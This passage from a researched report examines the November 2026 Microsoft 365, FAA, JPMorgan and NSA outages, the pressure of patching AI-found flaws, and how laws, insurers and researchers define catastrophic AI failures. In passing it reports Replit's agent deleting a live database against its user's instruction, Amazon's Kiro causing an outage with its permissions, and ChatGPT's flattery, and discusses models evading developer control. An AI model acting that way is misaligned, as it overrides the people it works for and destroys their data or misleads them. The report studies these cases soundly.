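81.4% × 1.2 ≈ 98%.

With all 100 servers working, the extra traffic would have raised the load to only 84%. The total traffic now needs the full capacity of 84 servers and only 86 are working, so if three more fail, the remaining 83 can't handle it.

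When a server fails, Microsoft's systems send its users to another one, and most users never notice. On 12 November this made the problem worse, because the redirected traffic made the surviving servers more likely to hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive.

Turning some users away would have been less harmful. If six of the 86 servers in the example failed, the other 80 could run at a safe 90% of capacity by accepting 72 servers' worth of traffic and refusing the remaining 12. One request in seven would fail, but the system would avoid losing four-fifths of its servers.

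Microsoft had also divided the gateway into thousands of units, and into regions, so that a failure in one would not spread to the rest. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that this isolation failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. That issue may matter most, because the overload could have stayed regional if the isolation had held.

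### Why the repair took a day

Engineers did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours after users lost service, that the main problem was the number of missing servers and not a surge in traffic. They could not reverse the change quickly with their ordinary rollback tools because it was months old, so they had to write an update that restored the earlier code for handling connections. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use.

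Restored servers then failed again because so many requests were waiting for them. If only 20 of the 100 servers in the example are still working and engineers bring back ten more, those 30 servers face 84 servers' worth of traffic, or 2.8 times what they can handle. Engineers therefore worked on large blocks of servers, in some cases more than half a region at a time. Releasing an update to a few machines first is usually safer, but here a few machines would have failed under the load.

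The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and Microsoft declared the incident over early on 14 November. El Cronista reports that Exchange Online raised its time limit for trying to deliver a message from 24 hours to 48, and that Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost. Under the old limit, some delayed messages might well have expired.

About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and users reported problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain the outage disrupted hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer, were disrupted. Some police forces had problems with email and online crime reports. Police chiefs told people with urgent concerns to telephone instead, according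 to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. This figure isn't directly comparable with Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike outage, which covered only the largest American companies. Losses from delayed email are also hard to estimate, because much of the work still gets done a day later.

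Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity differently and change what happens to Teams traffic during a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). It also plans to redistribute traffic differently so that one server's failure does not overload the next. These changes would also help against other defects, including undiscovered ones.

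### A router in Arkansas

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, the FAA stopped almost all departures across the United States for more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the September 2001 attacks, according to *FAA leader faces Congress* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radio and radar signals between remote sites and the centres where controllers work. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains it, was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The job included a new router to connect the FAA's older equipment with newer digital systems.

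FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the installation to a House subcommittee on 1 December, in testimony quoted by FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician first tried to install the router on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. He tried again on 13 November, with considerable difficulty. He did not know that a fault in the main fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and the router then flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line. Bedford called these findings preliminary.

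MeriTalk reported that older equipment on the network became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is 200 to 250 a second, which an ordinary modern web server could handle. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic had trouble with their radio and radar signals. The problems affected backup lines as well as primary ones, so the backups gave less protection than they should have.

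L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where workers had replaced similar equipment about three weeks earlier. The FAA also turned off broadcasting on about 60 similar routers. Airlines and other operators cancelled roughly 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Travel Noire (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, affecting over 1.5 million passengers.

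The FAA was changing its network gradually. L3Harris had installed 400 of the new routers, and only 69 were operational. A gradual rollout limits how many devices can be faulty, but it can't contain the damage if a single faulty device can flood everything connected to it. Containing that damage requires barriers inside the network, like the ones that failed at Microsoft.

### Who was to blame for the flood

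Bedford blamed a "bad installation". The day before he testified, L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible and the change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It also said it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software. But Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper business makes the new routers, told the Associated Press it had received no such request, Travel Noire reports.

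Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy went further than Bedford on 2 December. He told a Senate subcommittee that the router was sound and that L3Harris had set it up so that messages kept circulating, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's supervision of it. He also complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since the day after the failure.

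L3Harris did not explain why this router caused so much trouble when 68 of the same model were already in use, WPXI (2026) reported. Their use elsewhere counts against a simple incompatibility and in favour of something unusual at El Dorado, such as the broken fibre. The Amarillo router is harder to fit into Bedford's account, because workers had installed it weeks before. Duffy said in November that the work in El Dorado appeared to have set off the problems in Amarillo. If so, the routers may have had a weakness that only a bad installation exposed, and both sides could be partly right.

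Both sides have a stake in this dispute. L3Harris receives about $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network, and Duffy wants Congress to provide $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Duffy conceded that the FAA should have supervised the work better, and Bedford acknowledged that the mistake, whoever made it, exposed a flaw in the network's design.

The FAA also had an earlier warning. Bedford told lawmakers that a similar router problem disrupted air traffic in November 2009, without grounding the whole country, and that the FAA then adopted procedures to make such changes safer. "I don't think those have been effective," he said, as quoted by WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. This was the kind of medium-sized warning that Christiano feared might never come, but the procedures adopted after it did not stop a technician from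 forcing through an installation during a working afternoon.

### Why no aircraft was lost

Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, so controllers could still talk to pilots and track aircraft, according to AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*.

Stopping departures also made the controllers' job steadily easier. Each landing left one fewer aircraft to guide, and the only new ones were a few military, police and emergency flights and some arrivals from abroad. Aircraft waiting at an airport don't need radar, so air traffic control can fall back on a safe condition by keeping them there. Hospitals and power grids have no such option, because people still need treatment and electricity when the computers fail.

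In November 2026, controllers lost information but pilots kept full control of their aircraft, unlike in the 737 MAX accidents, where faulty software moved the aircraft itself. If every radio frequency and radar feed had failed at once, the ground stop would have done nothing for the 3,500 crews already flying, who would have had to avoid one another with much less help. The FAA limited the danger by acting early, but the agency also depended on equipment that happened to keep working.

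### A bank's software release and a spy agency's patch

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions for several hours on Monday 16 November. It blamed a software bug affecting its internal hardware systems and called the incident isolated. The failure was probably limited to Chase, although customers of other banks also complained and some news reports counted several bank outages that week. Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* explains that the other banks' services were working, as was Zelle, a service for sending money between banks, and that only their dealings with Chase were slow.

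An FBI official traced the disruption to software that JPMorgan had released earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. The cause was therefore probably an update, but not necessarily a security patch, since banks also release software to add features or fix ordinary bugs.

The next day the NSA lost NSANet, the internal network its staff use to share classified information. The agency first staggered arrivals at its Maryland headquarters and later told all but essential staff to stay away, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*. It said its most important work continued.

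In this case the link to AI is fairly clear. In October, AI helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the FBI, the NSA and CISA urgently warned organisations on 21 October to install the patches immediately or disconnect the affected systems until they could. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on the day of the outage that some systems were failing to restart after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

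The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". This is compatible with an urgent patch, since an agency can install one during planned maintenance. But the outage came 27 days after the warning, so it is less certain that the NSA rushed the patch than that the patch caused the outage. Even a well-tested patch can stop an old computer from restarting.

### How many patches there are

The clearest sign of the growing workload is Microsoft's November 2026 release, which fixed 1,235 security flaws, nearly 20 times the 63 fixed in the same month a year earlier. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports these figures. It also reports that VulnCheck, a security research firm, counted more than 100,000 newly published flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to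 AI.

Even a small risk in each repair matters when there are so many of them. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 63 repairs does so is

1 − 0.9999⁶³ ≈ 0.6%,

and for 1,235 repairs it is

1 − 0.9999¹²³⁵ ≈ 12%.

The failure rate is invented, and few organisations use every product that Microsoft repairs. Suppliers also bundle many repairs into one update, so 20 times as many flaws does not mean 20 times as many installations. But a bundle with more changes is harder to test, and when it breaks something, engineers have more possible causes to examine.

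Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Smaller organisations may not be able to do the same. Observer's columnist, who works with technology executives, describes teams that must install urgent patches, finish projects already promised and deliver new AI products, often with no one in charge of deciding which comes first. He suspects that this pressure contributed to some of the November outages but says he has no inside knowledge of any of them.

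### Which explanations hold up

Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and its later statements also ruled out AI agents. Ordinary automation did make two important decisions without human approval, when it moved the Teams traffic and when it redirected users from failed servers. The July fix was far too old to be part of the rush to patch PHP. Microsoft did not tell the Associated Press what the fix was for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), so it could in principle have been a response to some other flaw that AI had found. However, Microsoft's first statement traced the problem to "an earlier network capacity upgrade", which does not sound like a security patch.

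On the day of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators would check for a link to a new AI system that the FAA was introducing to help reroute aircraft. Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US* reported that the system runs from one location near Washington and only sends recommendations to the control centres. The explanations Bedford and Duffy later gave involve a router, a broken fibre and a contractor, but not AI. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Senator Mark Warner, who did the most to promote the patching explanation, said it did not apply to the ground stop, which he attributed to physical work on the fibre lines.

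JPMorgan's public statements mention a bug but not a patch, so the patching explanation for its outage depends on what people said in private. A spokesperson for Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages". Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Warner said he had spoken to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* (2026). As vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he may well have heard details that the bank did not publish. But he called his first assessment preliminary, and he used the outages to argue for an AI safety bill he had introduced.

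On 17 November, Clayton blamed the disruptions on companies patching "on much larger scale" than before, as quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. A day later he told a House committee that he had no indication the events were related. Both statements could be true. If every technology department is installing more patches in less time, each department is more likely to break something, even though no fault passes from one organisation to another. The failures would then result from the same pressure to patch quickly rather than from a shared defect, and using different suppliers would do little to prevent them.

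Coincidence also explains part of the cluster. According to TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026), the researcher Rohit Krishnan found that the cluster was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013. Its two largest failures, at Microsoft and the FAA, have no known connection to patching or to each other. After those failures made people nervous, smaller faults got more attention than usual. Newspapers around the world reported a 30-minute problem with United Airlines' apps for pilots and trouble signing in to Marriott's website.

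Some people blamed poor maintenance more than AI. Chris Krebs, who used to run CISA, thought NSANet's failure looked like a patch or update that had gone wrong, and Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* raises the question of why experienced organisations still find updates so difficult. This criticism is fair, but it is more compatible with the patching explanation than it appears. An organisation with old equipment and poor tests can get by when patches are rare, but the same weaknesses do much more damage when patches arrive every week.

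### A temporary cost or a lasting one

Warner expects more outages as companies hurry to install patches, followed by safer systems. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, similarly told Forlini that he thinks the number of newly found flaws will peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse.

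An example shows when he would be right. Suppose the world's software contains 100,000 undiscovered flaws, AI finds half of the remaining flaws each year, and programmers add 10,000 new ones at the end of each year. AI finds 50,000 flaws in the first year, 30,000 in the second and 20,000 in the third, and the number falls gradually towards 10,000 a year. The early rush ends because AI has cleared most of the backlog.

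The decline assumes that programmers, and the AI systems that now write much of their code, do not add flaws faster than before. If they added 50,000 a year instead of 10,000, AI would find 50,000 flaws every year and the workload would never fall. The decline also assumes that the backlog is fixed. A better model may find kinds of flaw that earlier models could not, so each new release could in effect add to the backlog. Mythos seems to have done this in April 2026, so the next few years could bring several peaks.

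Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, gave Forlini the opposing view that AI finds flaws at machine speed while companies still test and install the repairs at human speed. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt told TechRadar that a few months earlier security teams would have tested updates for longer and introduced them gradually, but they no longer had the time. Both men work for companies that sell technology services, and neither gave figures for how much testing time had shrunk. But the pressure they describe to patch quickly is real, because criminals now use AI to work out from a patch what it repairs, according to a Google report cited by the Los Angeles Times.

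AI could speed up the testing of patches. A system could install each patch on a copy of a company's computers, restart them and check that they still work. That kind of test might have caught the NSA's problem, but it would have been less likely to catch Microsoft's, because the defect appeared only on powerful machines under heavy and unusual traffic. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said that AI was not yet as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. If that remains true, faster testing will be more useful than faster patch-writing, because companies will need to reject more bad repairs.

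The October warning about PHP also offered organisations the option of disconnecting an affected system until they had a repair they trusted, instead of installing a patch quickly or remaining exposed while they tested it. Disconnecting it is also an outage, but the organisation can choose the hour, warn its customers and have staff ready to work without the system. A spy agency might be able to do that for an internal network over a weekend, but a hospital could do it only if its staff already knew how to work on paper.

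## Which failures would count as catastrophic in law, insurance and research

"Catastrophic" has no agreed meaning. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 cost about $7 billion by one estimate, which is seven times the threshold in three American laws on catastrophic AI risk but less than a tenth of the threshold in a large survey of AI experts. Some definitions also depend on how the harm happened. Legal definitions have the most practical effect because they determine which dangers companies must assess and which accidents they must report.

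### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives two thresholds for a catastrophic risk, and meeting either is enough. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

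- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same thresholds and list as California's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three definitions "virtually identical". California's law is already in force and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors.

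### Why an ordinary bad update falls outside

CrowdStrike's faulty file would not count under these laws, because no frontier model was involved. Suppose a frontier model writes a faulty update for hospital software, the supplier releases it and 60 patients die. The deaths exceed the threshold and the model contributed to them, but it did not help to make a weapon, attack a computer or escape anyone's control. Murder and assault generally require intent or something close to it. Involuntary manslaughter fits a fatal mistake better, but it is not on the list. The accident would therefore almost certainly fall outside all three laws.

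An AI agent that disobeys its user is harder to classify. Replit's agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to make no more changes. If a frontier model did that to a hospital's records and 60 patients died, a court might decide that it had evaded its user's control. "Evading" is not defined. It seems to mean getting round a restriction, so it may not cover an agent like Kiro, which used permissions it already had. On that reading, an agent's mistakes are less likely to count as catastrophic the more freedom a company gives it.

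SB 53's opening findings mention "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk. But the examples that follow are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so by "malfunctions" legislators probably meant only loss of control. The laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". One kind requires both a loss of control of the model and a resulting death or bodily injury, though a single death is enough. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which excludes near misses of those kinds.

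There is a reasonable case for leaving ordinary accidents out. These laws target dangers peculiar to the most capable models, and other rules already cover aircraft, medical devices and stockbrokers. A developer also can't foresee every program customers will write with its model. The case is weaker when the fault comes from the developer's own update to the model. If a new version began to misread drug doses, it could kill more than 50 people without doing anything on the list, and the developer would have been in the best position to test for the fault.

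The $1 billion threshold is also hard to apply, because not all financial losses count towards it. Property can be "tangible or intangible", but California and New York exclude falls in the value of shares. Neither the nearly $1 trillion that briefly vanished in the flash crash of 2010 nor the $25 billion fall in CrowdStrike's market value would count. It is less clear whether lost sales count. CrowdStrike's update left most computers physically undamaged, and much of the cost to customers was lost revenue and extra work. If lost income is not lost property, even the CrowdStrike outage might not have reached $1 billion.

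### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and one death is enough. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, the term covers any malfunction or other incident in which an AI system causes one of four kinds of harm, even indirectly:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
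- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition does not require an attacker or anything resembling a crime, so it covers an accidental bad update to an AI system if the harm is serious enough. The EU sets the reporting threshold well below catastrophe, partly because the definition has a different purpose, which is to give early warning of dangerous patterns.

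The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what would count as an incident for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring and credit scoring. Temporary downtime can count. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on that reading chooses the wrong treatment. But user errors that nobody could have expected do not count.

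The word "irreversible" excludes far more infrastructure disruptions than "serious" does. The draft gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example of a serious disruption, which describes almost any large outage. To be irreversible, a disruption must do something like destroy equipment that takes years to replace or lose essential records that nobody can reliably restore. If an AI system blacked out a whole country for a day and engineers restored power with nothing broken, the blackout would probably not qualify as an infrastructure incident, though it would still be a serious incident if one patient died because a ventilator stopped. Companies have two days to report an irreversible disruption and should send an initial report if they are not yet sure, so regulators may hear about some outages that turn out to be reversible.

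*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. It cites pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement. The objection is strongest where the draft defines a cause as something without which the harm would not have happened. If 400 similar trading agents crash a market, 399 would probably have crashed it too, so it is hard to call any one of them a cause. But the draft refers to the harm "in its concrete form", which might allow each agent to count as a cause, because 399 agents would have caused a slightly different crash.

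These reporting duties are not yet in force. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The page still lists the guidance as a draft.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The EU also has a code of practice for managing "systemic risk" from these models. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to risks that are specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and can spread "at scale across the value chain", but it sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

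*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four risks named in the code as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An ordinary bad update is not among them, but the paper also lists features that the code uses to help select risks, including high speed, cascading effects and harm that is hard to reverse. A faulty update to a model that thousands of companies use could have all three, so a developer would have good reason to consider that risk.

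### A million deaths or $100 billion

Researchers usually set the threshold much higher. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated AI risks anonymously and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Harm was "catastrophic" if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy. The scale measures harm whatever its cause, so accidents count.

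The next level down, "severe", covers up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. A loss between $10 billion and $100 billion belongs to neither level. An expert who expected a $50 billion outage had to round up or down, and rounding up would make catastrophe look more likely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad.

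The scale also weighs deaths against money very differently from the American laws. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching number of deaths gives

Delphi study: $100 billion / 1,000,000 = $100,000 per death,

California: $1 billion / 50 = $20 million per death or serious injury.

A software failure is therefore much more likely to reach the Delphi study's top level through cost than through deaths. An outage about 19 times as expensive as Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike would be catastrophic even if nobody died. To reach that level through deaths alone, an accident would have to kill about 2,900 times as many people as the two 737 MAX crashes combined.

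Other researchers use different definitions of "catastrophic". Chin uses the word for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use it for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population but allow recovery. That is roughly 800 million people, about as many as used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, so an update that made ChatGPT slightly worse could meet the definition if taken literally. Their historical examples, the Black Death and the 1918 flu, show that they mean far more severe harm, but the number of people a software failure affects is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

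### The six cases side by side

Three of the six cases involve two failures each, so the table has nine rows. A question mark means the answer is uncertain. The column on the American laws applies only their size thresholds, because none of the failures clearly met the laws' requirements about conduct. The EU column treats all the software as AI covered by the Act, although most of it was not.

| Failure | Deaths | Cost | Duration | Reversible | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion | EU serious incident | Delphi level |
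|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 0 | About $460 million | 45 minutes | No | No | ? | Severe |
| 737 MAX | 346 | Over $18 billion | 6 and 13 minutes | No | Yes | Yes | Severe by deaths, in the gap by cost |
| CrowdStrike | ? | Over $5.4 billion? | 78 minutes to spread, days to repair | Mostly | ? | ? | Severe? |
| ChatGPT's flattery | ? | ? | About 4 days | Partly? | ? | ? | ? |
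| Cloudflare, November 2025 | None known | ? | About 6 hours | Yes | ? | Probably not | ? |
| AWS, October 2025 | None known | ? | Over 14 hours | Mostly | ? | Probably not | ? |
| Amazon's Kiro | None known | Small? | 13 hours | Yes? | No | No | Below severe? |
| Microsoft 365 | ? | About $7 billion? | 24 hours | Mostly | ? | ? | Severe? |
| FAA ground stop | 0 | ? | Over 4 hours | Mostly | Probably not | Probably not | Severe? |

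The most important uncertain cells are those for deaths. Nobody has traced a death to the CrowdStrike or Microsoft outages, but both disrupted hospitals. The EU's draft guidance counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm to health, so the operations that British hospitals cancelled in November 2026 could count as such harm even if every patient survived. Courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths that families blame on it.

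The cost figures are also rough. Boeing's is its own estimate from January 2020 and mostly reflects the grounding of the fleet. Much of that money was therefore the cost of preventing a third crash. The totals for CrowdStrike and Microsoft are outside estimates. The ground stop has no reliable total, but it affected more than 1.5 million passengers over three days, and an average loss of $70 each would exceed $100 million. Knight clearly lost money, but the draft guidance describes harm to property mainly as damage that stops people from using the property, which does not fit a trading loss.

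On the known figures, none of the nine failures comes close to the Delphi study's catastrophic level. The 737 MAX is the only one that clearly passes the size threshold in the American laws, and either of its crashes would have passed it alone.

### Robodebt and the question of speed

Australia's Robodebt scheme did its harm slowly. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated rule to reclaim welfare payments. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the rule took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The rule assumed that she had earned

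A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If she could not find old payslips to prove otherwise, she was likely to receive a bill.

Officials had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the automated Robodebt scheme at its height started about 20,000 a week. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debts, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

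Under Robodebt, the government claimed about US$1.2 billion but collected only about US$530 million (at 70 US cents to the Australian dollar). The scheme passes the $1 billion threshold only if a false demand for money counts as a loss. Four years of separate bills would also be hard to call "a single incident". The EU's definition has no such limit, and the draft guidance covers large-scale interference with people's rights. But the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, so a formula that divides by 26 probably would not qualify.

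Speed matters for prevention. People had years to stop Robodebt, since government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law, and tribunal members began ruling against the debts in 2017. Nobody had years to stop CrowdStrike's file. A staged rollout might not have stopped Robodebt, because the wrong debts looked like savings, much as ChatGPT's flattery looked like satisfied users. It makes sense to study sudden failures separately, but not to reserve the word "catastrophic" for them, because spreading false debts over several years doesn't reduce the harm each one does.

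### What insurers fear

The insurance industry uses the word for much smaller events. Property Claim Services, which tracks large losses for American insurers, declares a catastrophe when an event causes at least $25 million of insured property damage and affects a significant number of policyholders and insurers. Insurers worry about AI because of the second condition. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

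The difficulty is the money an insurer must keep available. Suppose it sells 10,000 companies $1 million of cover each against failures of the same AI model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that makes every company claim in full. The average loss is

0.001 × 10,000 × $1 million = $10 million a year,

or only $1,000 per company. But the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in the bad year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, it costs $500 million, or $50,000 per company. The premium would have to be about 50 times the average loss. If the 10,000 companies had unrelated faults, the insurer would need far less, because the same reserve could stand behind all of them.

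An insurer could instead limit its total payment for any one event to $500 million. This would make the cover affordable by reducing the cost of keeping that money available to $2,500 per company, but each company would receive only $50,000 after the shared failure, or 5% of its loss.

### Leaving AI out of the policy

Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI altogether. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. From January 2026, they apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses against lawsuits over injury or damage. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for some policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported that AIG and Great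 American had also asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

The main argument for exclusions is that older policies were never priced for this risk. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and one fault could affect thousands of policies that do not mention AI. Insurers faced a similar problem with computer failures in general, and in 2020 the Lloyd's insurance market in London began requiring policies to state whether they covered them. With a clear exclusion, a company at least knows that it needs separate cover, which some insurers already sell. In 2025, for example, insurers at Lloyd's began covering losses from chatbots that perform worse than expected, through a company called Armilla.

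The argument against AI exclusions is that a broad one can remove cover for much more than the new risk. CrowdStrike's Falcon uses machine learning to detect some attacks, although the file that crashed computers in 2024 was a list of patterns rather than a machine-learning model. Under a broad enough exclusion, an insurer might refuse to pay for a similar outage because the product contained AI, and the customer might have to go to court to show that the AI played no part in it. Such disputes will become more common as AI features are added to ordinary software. Exclusions also leave victims with nobody to pay them if the company responsible goes bankrupt.

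An exclusion for failures that hit many clients at once would address the insurers' concern better than a general AI exclusion. It would let them keep covering a single company's faulty chatbot, and it would treat a bad configuration file the same as a bad AI model. But somebody would still have to bear the largest losses. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 the US government agreed to share the cost of the worst attacks. A similar promise for software failures would make cover easier to buy, but it could also weaken suppliers' incentive to prevent those failures.

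Insurers could also reward safer updates. If the AI supplier in the example released each new version to 1% of customers first and stopped if it failed, 100 companies would claim instead of 10,000. The insurer's maximum loss would fall from $10 billion to $100 million, and the cost of keeping that money available would fall from $50,000 to $500 per company. But the companies that buy the insurance usually don't control how their supplier releases updates, so insurers would have to persuade the supplier to release them gradually or charge its customers more.

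## What past software failures can and cannot predict

Nine well-known failures can illustrate what goes wrong with software, but they can't show how likely something worse is. To estimate that likelihood from past failures, researchers need a fairly complete count of them, a measure of how much software was in use, and some reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

### Two counts of deaths

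In a 1994 study, later reprinted in his book *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count all deaths worldwide from computer-related accidents up to the end of 1992. His main source was a professional newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann collected reports of computer failures. MacKenzie went through every issue and, where he could, checked each accident against an official inquiry or another independent investigation.

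He found about 1,100 deaths, give or take 1,000. A stricter definition of "computer-related" could cut the total to about 100. Counting accidents missing from the newsletter, especially those in factories and outside English-speaking countries, could roughly double the 1,100.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physical faults, mostly radio interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software errors | 30 | 3% |
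| Problems between people and computers | 988 | 92% |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% |

The table leaves out an unknown number of cancer patients, probably in the tens, who died after a hospital in Staffordshire gave them too little radiation. From 1982 to 1991, staff there made a correction by hand without realising that their new software already made it.

Two accidents account for the 30 deaths from software errors. A radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave two patients fatal overdoses, and in 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's fault came from an update. Programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock times but forgot to use it in one place, so two parts of the program calculated different times, and the difference grew the longer the system ran. By the time of the attack, the battery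 had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. The Army had already sent out a fix, but it arrived the day after the attack.

Three accidents account for 816 of the 1,075 deaths in MacKenzie's table, or 76%: an airliner crash in Antarctica in 1979, and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 and an Iranian one in 1988. Without them, the share of deaths due to software errors rises from 3% to 12%. Percentages that depend so heavily on three accidents are a weak basis for prediction.

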